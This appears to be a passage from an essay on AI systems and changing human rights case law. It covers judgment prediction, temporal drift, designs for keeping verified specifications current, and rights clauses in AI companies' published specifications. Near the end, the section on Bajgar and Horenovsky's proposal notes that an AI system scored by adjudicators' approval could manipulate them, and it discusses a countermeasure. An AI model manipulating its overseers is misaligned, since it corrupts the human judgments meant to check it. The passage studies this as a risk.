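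Many other studies have had a similar problem. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 did. Many of the rest gave the program text from the final judgment that included the verdict. A fairer test uses only material available before the ruling. In *JURI SAYS*, Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues describe a system that works from the case summaries the Court publishes early in the proceedings, often many years before it rules.

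### Older cases as a guide to newer ones

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, removed the Court's legal reasoning from the text and reached 75 per cent on average across nine articles. In that test they mixed cases from all years, so the program could learn from a 2016 judgment and then "predict" one from 2010. They next trained it only on older cases, for the three articles with the most data. These are the percentages it got right:

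| Training cases | Test cases | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years | All years | 80 | 80 | 72 | 77 |
| All years, smaller sample | All years | 78 | 78 | 72 | 76 |
| Up to 2013 | 2014–2015 | 72 | 64 | 69 | 68 |
| Up to 2013 | 2016–2017 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
| Up to 2005 | 2016–2017 | 69 | 59 | 46 | 58 |

The right baseline for these three articles is 76 or 77 per cent, not the 75 per cent for all nine. The program was therefore about eight to ten percentage points less accurate when predicting the next few years, and the smaller sample shows that a lack of training data did not cause the drop.

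The result for the ten-year gap is harder to interpret. The three researchers suggest that the issues under Article 8 had changed the most, which fits with the Court having extended that right to many new subjects. But the program also had far fewer cases to learn from, 144 on Article 8 instead of 350. With only 56 test cases, 46 per cent also can't be distinguished from guessing.

A neural language model showed a similar drop. In *PILOT*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well BERT, a model from 2018, predicted which articles a state had violated. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed violations and false alarms. BERT scored 0.80 when they split the cases at random and 0.68 when the test cases came later than the training cases. Their own method looks up similar earlier cases, gives older ones less weight and adjusts its prediction for the date.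 It scored 0.715, which recovers about a third of the loss.

### Temporal drift

Researchers call it temporal drift when the cases a model meets, or the right answers to them, gradually come to differ from those it learned from. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) measured it in *ChronosLex* on about 11,000 Strasbourg cases from 2001 to 2019. They split the training cases into an older and a newer half, trained a model on each, and tested both on later cases. In predicting violations, the model trained on the older half had an F1 score of 62.9 out of 100, and the one trained on the newer half 64.5. A model trained on both halves scored 67.0, so old cases remain useful.

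They also compared vocabularies and found that the wording of the newer half was closer to that of the test cases, even among cases about the same article. Because a single dividing date might coincide with an unusual event such as the pandemic, they ran a "streaming" evaluation, in which a model trains on all cases up to a given year, predicts the next year's, and then repeats the process one year later.

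The obvious remedy is incremental training, which feeds the model one year of cases at a time, in order. In the streaming evaluation on Strasbourg violations, this lowered the average score from 69.3 to 68.3, apparently because the model overfitted to recent cases. Continual learning methods counter this by replaying some old cases or protecting what the model has already learned. They raised the score to about 70, roughly one point above ordinary training. This gain is small compared with the year-to-year variation in scores, which was about four points.

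Santosh and colleagues also tried methods that look for patterns that hold in every period. One reached 76.3, but it scored lower than ordinary training when every article counted equally. It seems to have done better on the common articles but worse on the rare ones, which is a problem if the rare ones protect people too.

Later work on a national legal system gives more support to incremental training. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) used 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions from three periods. General-purpose models retrained in chronological order did not forget the earlier periods, while retraining in reverse order caused severe forgetting. Training first on Swiss cases did not prevent performance from declining over time.

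None of these scores shows how much of the drift comes from changes in the law, because the Court's caseload, judges and drafting style also change. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, found that committees, which handle matters of settled case law, gave 65 per cent of the judgments in their sample from mid-2019 to late 2021 and 75 per cent of those in the following period. A model could do worse on the later cases even if no right had changed in meaning. Santosh and colleagues point out that isolating a new reading would require nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find. *Cossey* and *Goodwin* come close, but a single pair is not enough to measure drift.

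### GPT-5.4 on Strasbourg cases

Those experiments used small models trained for the task on labelled cases. Current language models are trained on far more text and can process a whole judgment along with the question, so the older scores don't indicate what current models can do. Two studies from 2026 tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, collected 30 recent cases on freedom of expression, which Article 10 protects, and reported results for 22 of them. They gave the model the facts and the relevant national law, and asked for an assessment and a verdict. They tested it without guidance on method, with the steps of the Court's test set out by an expert, and with steps the model worked out from the Court's guide to Article 10. The model was right in 82 per cent of cases without guidance and in 77 per cent with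 either kind of guidance. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77 per cent.

The gap between 77 and 82 per cent is one case out of 22, and that sample is too small to establish whether the model can beat that simple rule. The ratings of its reasoning are more informative. Three law students compared each assessment with the Court's and preferred the assessments that followed the expert's steps, but the quality of the reasoning barely correlated with whether the verdict was correct.

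One case, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that such papers can hide messages and that checking them all would overburden staff. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point. It also gave weight to a Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding. Raina and colleagues saw this kind of mistake repeatedly. Their study does not show whether the model would rely on outdated Strasbourg judgments, because they gave it the list of precedents that the Court had cited.

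Pu and colleagues instead tested how well models predict the money the Court can award for suffering and humiliation when it finds a violation. The Court has no published formula for the amount. The researchers collected 14,575 judgments and tested predictions on those from December 2021 to March 2026. GPT-5.4, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong by about €16,300 on average. A conventional statistical model trained on features of earlier cases was wrong by €9,900, and always guessing the median award gave an error of €11,000. A few very large awards account for much of these averages. For a harder group of cases, which included every Grand Chamber judgment in the test period, the average error rose to €39,900 for GPT-5.4 and €21,000 for the statistical model.

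The same study shows that a model predicts more accurately when it is given text written with the outcome in mind. When Pu and colleagues gave another language model the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning on compensation, its average error fell from €18,200 to €8,800.

GPT-5.4 already has a successor, GPT-5.5, which Raina and colleagues used as one of their graders, so neither study sets an upper limit on what models could do by the end of 2026.

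### Noticing that the law has changed

A model that looks up case law has to identify when a later judgment has displaced an earlier one. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 instances in which the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled itself. Each model received the full text of the overruling decision and had to name the case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73 per cent of the time and GPT-5 71 per cent. GPT-5's success rate was 82 per cent on decisions since 1954 but 35 per cent on those before 1882.

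The models tested were from mid-2025, and newer ones may do much better. But the test was also easier than the same task would be in Strasbourg, because the American judges had announced that they were overruling earlier decisions. In the Belarus cases, the judges left *Ilias and Ahmed* in force and made an exception to it, a change that a search for overruled cases would not find.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) calls the automatic detection of overturned cases an unresolved research problem, and commercial legal databases still employ editors to do it. Changes to statutes are easier to track. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared the legislation in force on the day of each of 156,650 Thai court decisions with the current text, and found that 51 per cent of the decisions cite legislation that has since changed. The same comparison would not detect changes in how courts interpret Article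 3, because its wording has stayed the same. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), search systems handle changes of meaning through case law less well than any other kind of legal change.

Giving the model an official list of replaced documents helps only if the list is complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), language models checked whether cited documents were still in force. With a correct list, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the models missed many replacements they had been able to spot from the texts alone, usually without comment. Warning them that the list might be incomplete largely restored their performance but also brought back their false alarms. An outdated list of superseded judgments could therefore make a model less likely to notice that another judgment has since been superseded.

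### Predicting a ruling and applying a right

A model can correctly predict a judgment from information that has nothing to do with the human right at issue. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling also trained a program on only the surnames of the judges in each case, and it predicted the outcome correctly 65 per cent of the time. Such predictions might be useful to a lawyer, but the judges' identities are no reason to tell a prisoner that his cell is acceptable.

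Legal realists, who think judges respond mainly to the facts and much less to legal rules, might defend prediction as a form of interpretation. If they are right, a model that has learned which facts lead the court to find a violation has learned much of what the law is in practice. Aletras and colleagues saw some support for realism in their results, since the facts predicted outcomes better than the legal arguments did. They were cautious because many of their cases had no section on the law, and because the cases that reach judgment in Strasbourg may be the ones that the rules don't settle.

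That selection also limits what a predictor can learn. In 2015, single judges rejected or struck out some 78,700 applications, while the Court gave 891 judgments on the merits. The Court's public database leaves out the rejected applications, so a model trained on published judgments learns from few examples of treatment that plainly complies. But a cell-allocation system would make thousands of routine decisions that nobody would ever take to Strasbourg.

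Models may also learn what a right covers better than they learn its limits. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022), a leading model of the time scored 75 out of 100 at identifying claims that succeeded, but only 10 at identifying claims that failed, and the second score was worse than random guessing. The low score was partly due to a flaw in the task, since the facts alone do not show which rights the applicant's lawyer invoked. Still, someone who relied on such a model would learn little about the limits of a right.

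### Reversals

Few judgments change how a right is interpreted, so they barely affect a model's average score. Suppose the Court decides 1,000 cases and adopts a new reading in five of them. A model that gets those five wrong and the rest right has missed every change in the law but is still 99.5 per cent accurate.

A trained model would probably get cases wrong when a court changes its interpretation of the law, because it bases its predictions on similar past cases. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), which forecast ordinary American lawsuits from documents filed before the outcome, found that the results of comparable earlier cases were the strongest signal. The comparable cases for Christine Goodwin's complaint were *Rees*, *Cossey* and *Sheffield and Horsham*, and the applicants had lost all three. A model trained on facts and outcomes would have predicted that she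 would lose too.

A model that was also given the judges' opinions would have had more evidence that the Court might change its position. By 1998 the majority on Article 8 had narrowed to a margin of two votes, and Judge Freeland had warned that he might change his mind. A careful reader in 2001 could have thought a reversal likely. But such signs do not show which case will bring the change, and a system that acted on them early would be applying a right that the Court had not yet recognised.

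A lawyer who reads *Goodwin* stops relying on *Rees* immediately, because one Grand Chamber judgment that reverses a position outweighs any number of older ones. The training methods described above have no such rule. Cao and colleagues give older precedents less weight but ignore the rank of the court that decided them, and incremental training treats a landmark ruling like any other case from that year. A classifier might need many later judgments that follow the new reading before its predictions changed. A language model given the judgment with its instructions could in principle apply it at once, but only if someone has noticed that the judgment matters and supplied it.

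## Could a verified specification be built to follow new rulings?

A system can apply a new judgment only after somebody has noticed it and put it into a form the system can use. Engineers who expect the case law to change can plan for this before they write the first proof. At least five designs are available. They differ in how much of the proof remains valid after a ruling and in whom people must trust for what it no longer covers.

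### Dated versions

Engineers can issue a new version of a specification when a court changes its interpretation of a right. Suppose the European Court of Human Rights raised the minimum space per prisoner in a shared cell from three square metres to four. Lawyers would write down the new interpretation, and engineers would turn it into a formal rule and add anything the rule required to the world model. The verifier would then check the system again, and an official would sign a new certificate naming the Court and the date. The old rule would stay on file so that anyone could see which version governed a past decision.

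The new proof shows that every prisoner has four square metres, as the reading requires. People want this kind of assurance from a proof, but they still have to trust the translators and whoever watches for new judgments. The main weakness is the delay between a judgment and the new certificate.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to limit such delays, although their aims were reliability and shorter proofs, not keeping up with changes in the law. An operator can deploy a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has cleared it again. If a prison's certificate lasted 90 days and officials reviewed the case law before each renewal, no ruling would go unnoticed for more than 90 days, and the average delay would be 45 days if rulings arrived at random times. This works only if the reviewers recognise the relevant rulings.

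The new proof may not be ready when the old certificate expires. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller in traffic, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. A prison's backup could leave everyone in their current cells while an officer assigned cells to new arrivals. A border system may have no such safe state. A gate that stays shut can leave someone in danger, and no government would accept a gate that opens for everyone.

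The system may also already be in breach when the Court issues a ruling. If every prisoner has 3.1 square metres on the day of the judgment, the verifier cannot prove that everyone always has at least four, because nobody does at the start. The engineers need a transitional rule, such as "every cell complies within thirty days". Unless the Court has set a deadline, they have to choose the number of days themselves.

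### Open predicates

Engineers can instead leave the disputed term blank, as Sergot's team did with "good character". The specification then doesn't define degrading treatment. It requires the system to look up the answers of a named interpreter and to avoid whatever the interpreter has forbidden. If x is a situation, a is an action and I is the interpreter's set of answers, the verifier proves:

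*For every possible I and every situation x, system S never takes an action a for which I(x, a) = forbidden.*

Because the proof covers every possible I, it still holds after a new ruling. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in a similar way. The world model lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks the specification for each possibility. In this case, the person is the interpreter. When a ruling arrives, somebody changes the stored answers and the system follows the new ones immediately, without a new proof.

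The proof cannot cover every I. An interpreter who forbade all actions, including doing nothing, would leave the system with no way to comply, so the engineers must assume that at least one action is always allowed. They must also decide whether a missing answer means "permitted", which lets the system do anything the interpreter has not considered, or "forbidden", which stops the system whenever circumstances are slightly unfamiliar.

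The proof guarantees only that the system follows the interpreter's answers. If those answers permit torture, a system that tortures people still satisfies the theorem. The guarantee is useful, but people still have to trust whoever supplies the answers, and this would rarely be the Court. Its judges decide cases years after the events and do not answer queries from a cell-allocation system. An official or a contractor would have to derive thousands of answers from a small number of judgments, so the system would in practice follow that person's reading of the law.

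The interpreter also cannot tell apart situations that the queries describe identically. If a ruling concerns something the queries leave out, such as noise, the engineers still have to extend the model.

### Florida and the Fourth Amendment

Lawyers face the same choice whenever one law refers to another. The law can adopt the other text as it stands on a particular date, which is called static incorporation by reference, or it can also adopt any later changes, which is called dynamic incorporation. Dated versions are a static design, and open predicates are a dynamic one.

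Florida has used both approaches for the same right. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. The Florida Legislature's *Searches and seizures of vehicles carrying contraband* (1927) adopted a single US Supreme Court judgment, dated 2 March 1925, as state law on searching vehicles for illegal liquor and other contraband. In 1982 Florida's voters amended section 12 of the state's declaration of rights, in the Florida Senate's *Constitution of the State of Florida* (1968), so that judges must interpret the state's own right against unreasonable searches "in conformity with the 4th Amendment", as the US Supreme Court interprets it.

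The amendment did not specify whether it covered only the rulings that existed in 1982. The Supreme Court of Florida held in 1988 that it covered later ones too, and that decision later affected the case of Antonio Perez. Two Miami police officers saw Perez apparently pass something to another man, and one of them told him to stop, although the state later conceded that they had no reasonable suspicion. Perez ran, dropped a stolen revolver and was caught. The trial judge excluded the gun from evidence because the police had found it through an illegal stop. While Perez's case was pending, the US Supreme Court held in another case that the police have not seized a person who runs away until they catch him or he gives in. In *Perez v. State* (1993), the Florida court applied that ruling and allowed the gun as evidence, which narrowed the right in Florida without any change to the words of the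 state's constitution.

Four of the seven Florida judges thought the voters had meant to adopt only the rulings existing in 1982. The dynamic reading survived because one of the four, Justice Overton, respected precedent and voted to keep it. He counted more than fifty later federal decisions that had already entered Florida law under that reading. Justice Kogan, who had supported the dynamic reading in 1988, said he had assumed the US Supreme Court "would not subtract from the rights" that its rulings already recognised when the voters approved the amendment in 1982. Engineers who tied an open predicate to the European Court's reading of Article 3 in 2019 might have made the same assumption before the Belarus judgments.

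Overton originally objected to dynamic incorporation as a form of delegation. He argued that the people's representatives should control new laws, and that the dynamic reading gave this control to an outside body that did not answer to the state's citizens. An earlier Florida case had held that the legislature may not adopt future federal acts or agency rulings in advance. *State Adoption of Federal Law*, an article in the *University of Florida Law Review*, calls the link ill-conceived because it undermines the independence of state courts, and recommends repealing it.

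In *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, Larkin (2015) makes a similar complaint about the Lacey Act, an American statute that makes it a federal crime to import plants or animals in violation of another country's law. Larkin, who works for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that this lets every foreign government define part of an American offence. He argues that criminal laws should be precise, fixed, easy for the public to find and understandable to an average person. Prisoners could reasonably ask that a formal rule deciding where they sleep meet the same standards.

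American federal agencies must use the static method when they adopt an outside publication, such as a technical standard, into their rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the adoption covers only the approved edition, not later revisions. *Repairing the Reference Canon* (Hartnett, 2025) explains that when a statute does not specify a method, courts currently treat a reference to a general body of law as dynamic and a reference to a specific law as static. If engineers followed that convention, "comply with human rights law" would include later changes, while "comply with *Muršić*" would not.

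Dynamic incorporation also has advantages. According to *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, an article on the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*'s website, it saves lawmakers work, sometimes produces better rules and helps governments solve problems that require joint action. The article also warns that the harder the arrangement is to revoke, the closer it comes to giving up sovereignty. The delegation objection seems fairly weak for a state-run system in Europe, because the states have already given the Court jurisdiction over what the Convention means. It is stronger when a private company ties its product to a court that has no authority over the company's customers.

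### Every plausible reading at once

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to cover a set of specifications instead of just one. Engineers could therefore list the readings that a court might reasonably adopt and prove that the system satisfies all of them. If the list includes minimum areas of 3, 3.5 and 4 square metres, the system must provide at least 4. If the Court later raises its minimum from 3 to 4, the old proof covers the new reading. If the Court chooses 4.5, the engineers need a new proof, so people have to trust whoever made the list to have anticipated the Court's rulings.

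This design works well when the readings contain only prohibitions and the system is free to do nothing. In France, for example, camera software that never reports a veiled woman satisfies both the European Court, which allows the ban, and the Human Rights Committee, which objects to it. The design can fail when a reading requires the system to act.

Suppose a prison has two prisoners, one of them at risk of suicide, and two cells of seven square metres each. Under reading A, it is degrading to give prisoners less than four square metres each in a shared cell. Under reading B, three square metres each is enough, but it is inhuman to leave someone at risk of suicide alone overnight.

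| Assignment | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Both in one cell, with 3.5 square metres each | Forbidden | Permitted |
| One in each cell | Permitted | Forbidden |

The system has one lawful assignment under either reading alone but none under both together, so the verifier cannot certify any system for this prison. Finding this out before deployment helps, because the prison could enlarge a cell or have an officer sit with the prisoner at night. If the conflict appears only once the system is running, the software has to violate one of the readings.

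The engineers could also give each reading a probability. If reading A were 60 per cent likely and reading B 40 per cent, a system that followed the likelier one would put the prisoners in separate cells. If the estimate was wrong, the prisoner at risk of suicide would bear the consequences. The system might choose differently if it also weighed how much harm each mistake would do, but somebody would have to decide how much worse a suicide is than a cramped cell.

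### Stopping and asking people

A system could also decide the clear cases itself and refer the doubtful ones to people. The verifier would prove that the system never acts on a case it has classed as doubtful without a person's approval. When a ruling arrived, officials would widen the class of doubtful cases to include everything the ruling might affect, and human reviewers would apply the new reading straight away, without waiting for an engineer to formalise it.

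The number of reviewers this requires is easy to calculate:

reviewers = decisions per day × share referred × hours per case ÷ working hours per day

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and refers 2 per cent of them to reviewers. The British government gave an hour and a half as the time needed to correct a Universal Credit case by hand. If each referral takes that long and each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, the office needs five reviewers. If a ruling raised the share of decisions referred to 20 per cent, the office would need fifty.

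An office with six reviewers could handle 24 cases a day, but 200 would arrive each day, so about 5,300 would be waiting after thirty working days. Even if the engineers then finished a new rule and the share fell back to 2 per cent, the office could clear only four old cases a day, and clearing the backlog would take more than five years.

People may suffer while they wait. A delay may be harmless for a prisoner who wants a transfer, but not for someone stuck at a border in winter. Reviewers under pressure may also start approving whatever the software suggests. The proof would still hold, since a person would have approved each action, but the approval would do very little to check the software.

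Another weakness of referral is that a system may be confidently wrong, as a program trained on the cases before *Goodwin* would probably have been. People therefore have to trust the test for doubt as much as the reviewers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems search for cases where two candidate specifications give different results. The operator could then refer those cases to people even when the software was confident, but only if someone had already thought of the second specification.

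### Rules that only tighten

Another design accepts new prohibitions but never removes old ones. If φ(t) is the current specification and ρ is what a new ruling requires, the next specification is:

φ(t+1) = φ(t) and ρ

The engineers must prove ρ, but anything the system could not do before remains forbidden. This protects people if a government captures a court and obtains looser interpretations from it. It also means no one has to judge whether a narrowing was justified.

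The Belarus judgments show how the system would respond when a court narrows a right. The system would keep the 2019 rule, under which a state must check a neighbouring country's asylum procedure before it removes anyone there without examining their claim, so people like the four Cubans would still be protected. The 2026 judgments also contain a stricter element, the duty to screen for people who are evidently vulnerable. The system would add this duty but ignore the exception that came with it. The resulting specification would require both the asylum check and the screening duty, a combination no court has required.

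A specification that only tightens stops working when one person's protection limits another's, although it may be acceptable to people who think more protection is always better. Suppose a court holds that a newspaper violates a man's privacy by keeping his name in an online report of an old conviction. Years later the court changes its mind and holds that removing such names violates readers' freedom of expression. Both rulings tighten a right, so the specification keeps both. The newspaper's software is then forbidden both to keep the name and to remove it. Such a specification will tend to accumulate mistakes as well as contradictions. If a translator wrote 40 square metres instead of four, nobody could correct it, because that would loosen the requirement.

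EU law is more flexible. Some rights appear in both the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention. According to the official explanation reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Scope and interpretation of rights and principles*, the meaning of these rights depends partly on the Strasbourg Court's case law, and the Charter may protect them more than the Convention does, but never less. The EU's minimum therefore rises when Strasbourg raises its standard, but the EU need not follow when Strasbourg lowers it. Lawyers disagree about how firm this link is, and *The Relationship Between the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2015) concludes that Strasbourg's case law does not strictly bind the EU's own court.

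Engineers could borrow the idea by adding stricter rulings to the specification automatically and requiring a separate human decision before loosening any rule. People could still correct mistakes, but it would be harder to weaken a right quietly. This would not solve the newspaper's problem, because a ruling that is stricter for one person is looser for the other.

### Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal

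Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal to constrain AI systems by negative human rights combines several of these designs. States would agree on a convention listing the protected rights and set up bodies to decide cases under it. An action would comply with human rights if, and only if, those bodies would judge that it did. The bodies would decide only a small minority of cases, and in the rest the AI system would predict their judgment before acting.

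The system would estimate how likely each plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be, and combine the two into an expected penalty. A risk of cutting off someone's little finger would get a smaller penalty than an equal risk of killing them. The system could not carry out any plan whose penalty exceeded a certain threshold, and smaller penalties would still count against a plan. The threshold has to be above zero because nearly every action involves some risk.

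They also propose a penalty of R/p for a violation, where R is the most reward the system could ever earn from its task. They describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, which seems to be a slip. With R at 100 and p at 99.99 per cent, the penalty would be barely more than 100, and a plan that earned the full reward would be worth carrying out even with a 90 per cent chance of a violation. The formula makes sense if p is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. With R still at 100 and p at one in 10,000, the penalty is a million, and even a one-in-1,000 risk of a violation carries an expected penalty of 1,000, ten times the most the system could earn.

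At its centre this is an open predicate, since the convention's adjudicators decide what the rights mean and can overrule their earlier decisions. But the system relies on a prediction of what they would decide, so a verifier could at most prove that it never carries out a plan whose *predicted* penalty is too high. The proof would not show that the system obeys the adjudicators, and a predictor trained on past cases may be slow to follow a landmark ruling. As a partial remedy, Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that the predictor work from explicit instructions as well as past cases, because people can change instructions more easily than they can retrain the model.

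For uncertain cases, the proposal borrows from other designs the idea that the system should prefer plans that people have already approved, do nothing where that is safe, or ask for help. The system can also favour stricter readings and avoid anything that some part of the international system might consider a violation. This is much more feasible for negative rights, because a system can usually respect prohibitions by doing nothing. The drawback is that the proposal leaves out positive duties, such as screening migrants for vulnerability before removing them.

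Bajgar and Horenovsky warn that an AI system that scores well when adjudicators approve of its actions has a reason to manipulate them. Other designs with a human interpreter share this danger. In one countermeasure they discuss, the system describes the likely consequences of each plan, and a random choice determines whether the plan is carried out. If it is, people check whether the description was accurate. If it isn't, a later and better-equipped panel judges the plan from the description. The effects of a plan that was never carried out cannot have influenced the panel, but a misleading description still could, which is why the accuracy checks matter. Bajgar and Horenovsky call manipulation one of the main open problems with their proposal.

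They expect private companies, under strict public regulation, to provide most of the training data and do "most of the heavy lifting". In practice, those companies would decide much of what the rights mean. States would have delegated that question to adjudicators, but most systems would receive the adjudicators' answers through the companies, working as contractors.

### The power to change the rule

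Each of these designs requires someone to turn a judgment into a rule, a list of answers or an instruction to reviewers. Whoever does this has discretion, for instance over whether a rule based on the Belarus judgments keeps the general condition that a person faces no real risk.

None of the obvious candidates for translating new rulings into formal rules is ideal. A company profits from a loose reading. A ministry would be translating judgments against its own government. The Court's registry knows the case law well, but a formula from the registry would look more authoritative than it was. An independent body that included lawyers, engineers and people affected by the system would probably be best, though whoever appointed its members could influence its decisions.

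Such a body could have two teams independently translate the judgment into formal rules. It could then use a program to find cases where the two sets of rules gave different results, and openly decide the points on which the judgment was unclear. Dalrymple and colleagues regard such outside scrutiny as an advantage of written specifications, because regulators and the public can read and dispute them. The rules for American federal agencies offer a modest model. According to the eCFR, the online edition of those rules, an agency that adopts an outside text must state its title, date and edition, and where people can examine it. A translated judgment could include the same details, along with the passage on which each clause is based.

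The members of the body would then sign the rule, and the software would accept only rules signed by enough of them, for example four of seven. A verifier can prove that the software never applies an unsigned rule. The proof shows where a rule came from, but not that the rule matches the judgment.

Some signed rules will be wrong. The body should be able to withdraw one quickly and return to the previous version, and the operator should keep records that identify everyone the mistake affected. Returning to the previous version is unsafe if the judgment forbade something that version permitted, because the system would start doing it again. In that case, it may be better to refer the affected cases to people until a correct translation is ready.

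A captured court is a harder problem because its rulings can be formally valid. Signatories who must translate every ruling would put the captured court's decisions into every machine, but if they may refuse, they become a higher court that no one appointed. For example, critics called the Belarus judgments devastating, but an independent court had reached them after hearing both sides. Signatories who refused to apply them would have been overruling that court, even if their motives were good.

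A reasonable compromise would let the signatories delay, but not block, a ruling that loosens a right, and would require them to publish their reasons. The delay would give a legislature time to respond, and the legislature could name another interpreter if the court had lost its independence. Someone must have the power to replace the interpreter, or the delegation becomes irrevocable. But a government that dislikes an honest court could abuse that power to find a more agreeable one.

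| Design | How a new ruling enters | What the proof covers | Whom people must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated versions | Engineers write a new rule and prove it | The content of one reading on one date | Translators, and whoever watches for rulings | The old rule applies until the new proof is ready |
| Open predicates | Somebody changes the stored answers | Obedience to the answers, whatever they are | Whoever supplies the answers | The system obeys a bad or captured interpreter |
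| Every plausible reading | The proof already covers it, or engineers add it to the list | The content of every listed reading | Whoever makes the list | The list omits a reading, or no permitted action remains |
| Stopping and asking people | Officials widen the class of doubtful cases | No action in a doubtful case without approval | Reviewers, and the test for doubt | Cases pile up, or the system is confidently wrong |
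| Rules that only tighten | Engineers add the stricter parts and prove them | Every prohibition so far | Translators, whose mistakes are permanent | It ignores narrowing rulings, and conflicting rights leave no permitted action |

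## How do AI specifications in use deal with changing rights?

AI companies already publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules mention human rights. The companies write the rules in ordinary English and use them in training. No verifier checks a model against the rules, so there is no certificate to go out of date. But the meaning of a right can still change after a company has trained a model on it. How well the model reflects the new meaning depends on which text its rules refer to, who may change that text, and how long a change takes to reach the model.

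### Anthropic's two constitutions

In May 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of principles that it called a constitution. It took some of them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI constitution to promote ethical behavior and development*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said such principles "enjoy broad agreement and were created in a participatory way".

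Colwell's *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic’s Claude Is* reproduces the list of principles, one of which is that the model should choose the response that "most discourages and opposes torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment". This wording is close to that of Article 3 of the European Convention, and neither text defines "degrading".

Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's training method as one in which the model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. To apply the principle on degrading treatment, the model had to rely on whatever idea of such treatment it had formed from its training text, which probably mixed news stories, novels and legal writing from many different years. The principle therefore fixed an interpretation of sorts, but one that could not be traced to a particular date or interpreter. An auditor who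 wanted to know whether the model's idea matched the position before or after *Bouyid* would have had to test the model on cases. The auditor could not have settled the question from the Declaration either, because it has no court or committee of its own to issue new interpretations.

Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about Claude's character and values. The company said in Fortune that it wanted models to apply broad principles instead of following specific rules mechanically. The document lists opposition to torture among the basic norms that most people share. Anthropic does not derive this norm from a treaty or leave its meaning to a court. Where the text needs interpreting, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself".

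In Dworkin's terms, Anthropic has given the model concepts and left it to work out the conceptions. This makes the document much more adaptable than a formula about floor space, but it also makes the model an interpreter, and one that works without opposing parties or dissenting colleagues. Anthropic limits this danger with a short list of things Claude must never do, however good the argument for them seems. The list includes helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties but not torture, although the Convention bans torture absolutely.

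The document also covers cases where the law becomes weaker. Anthropic does not want Claude's support for checks and balances on power to depend on whether the law requires them, so Claude should not drop its support for a check just because a government repeals it. This is somewhat like the rules that only tighten, though it relies on the model's judgement rather than a proof.

Anthropic decides on revisions to its constitution. In 2023 it described the document as "neither finalized nor is it likely the best it can be" and invited outside feedback. It replaced the document two years and eight months later. The new version does not fully fit some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses, so a prison service that bought one of these models would have to ask which rules Anthropic had trained it on.

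### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has repeatedly revised its specification, the Model Spec, since 2024. The version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made the change because models now need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

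Human rights appear in the red-line principles of OpenAI's Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "human safety and human rights are paramount" to its mission, and that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate grave harms such as torture, persecution or mass surveillance. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these principles unchanged.

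OpenAI's red lines name no treaty, court or committee. This matters more for "mass surveillance" than for the plainest forms of torture. In 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has strong enough safeguards. OpenAI would have to decide whether its red line forbids even bulk interception with those safeguards, or only surveillance without them.

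One purpose of the Spec's "root" rules, which no developer or user can override, is to stop models from violating laws. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws", a change he thinks is a mistake. The phrase is a dynamic reference, since it covers whatever the law is at the time.

A requirement to follow the law brings in human rights only indirectly, because human rights treaties bind states. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a British public authority acts unlawfully if it violates a right under the European Convention on Human Rights. A new judgment from the Strasbourg court can therefore change what a British prison service may lawfully ask a model to do, but it changes nothing for a private landlord in Texas. The model must also know the current law, and language models can miss a change in case law.

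National law can also conflict with human rights. In the 2025 version of its specification, OpenAI promised that adapting ChatGPT to a particular place would not override more important principles, except to comply with the law. It also promised to be open about adaptations to local laws, especially when they could affect fundamental human rights. Suppose a government required chatbots to withhold information from associations with foreign funding. The Human Rights Committee would probably condemn this requirement, but OpenAI could comply and disclose that it had. Disclosure would help critics, but the associations would still not get the information.

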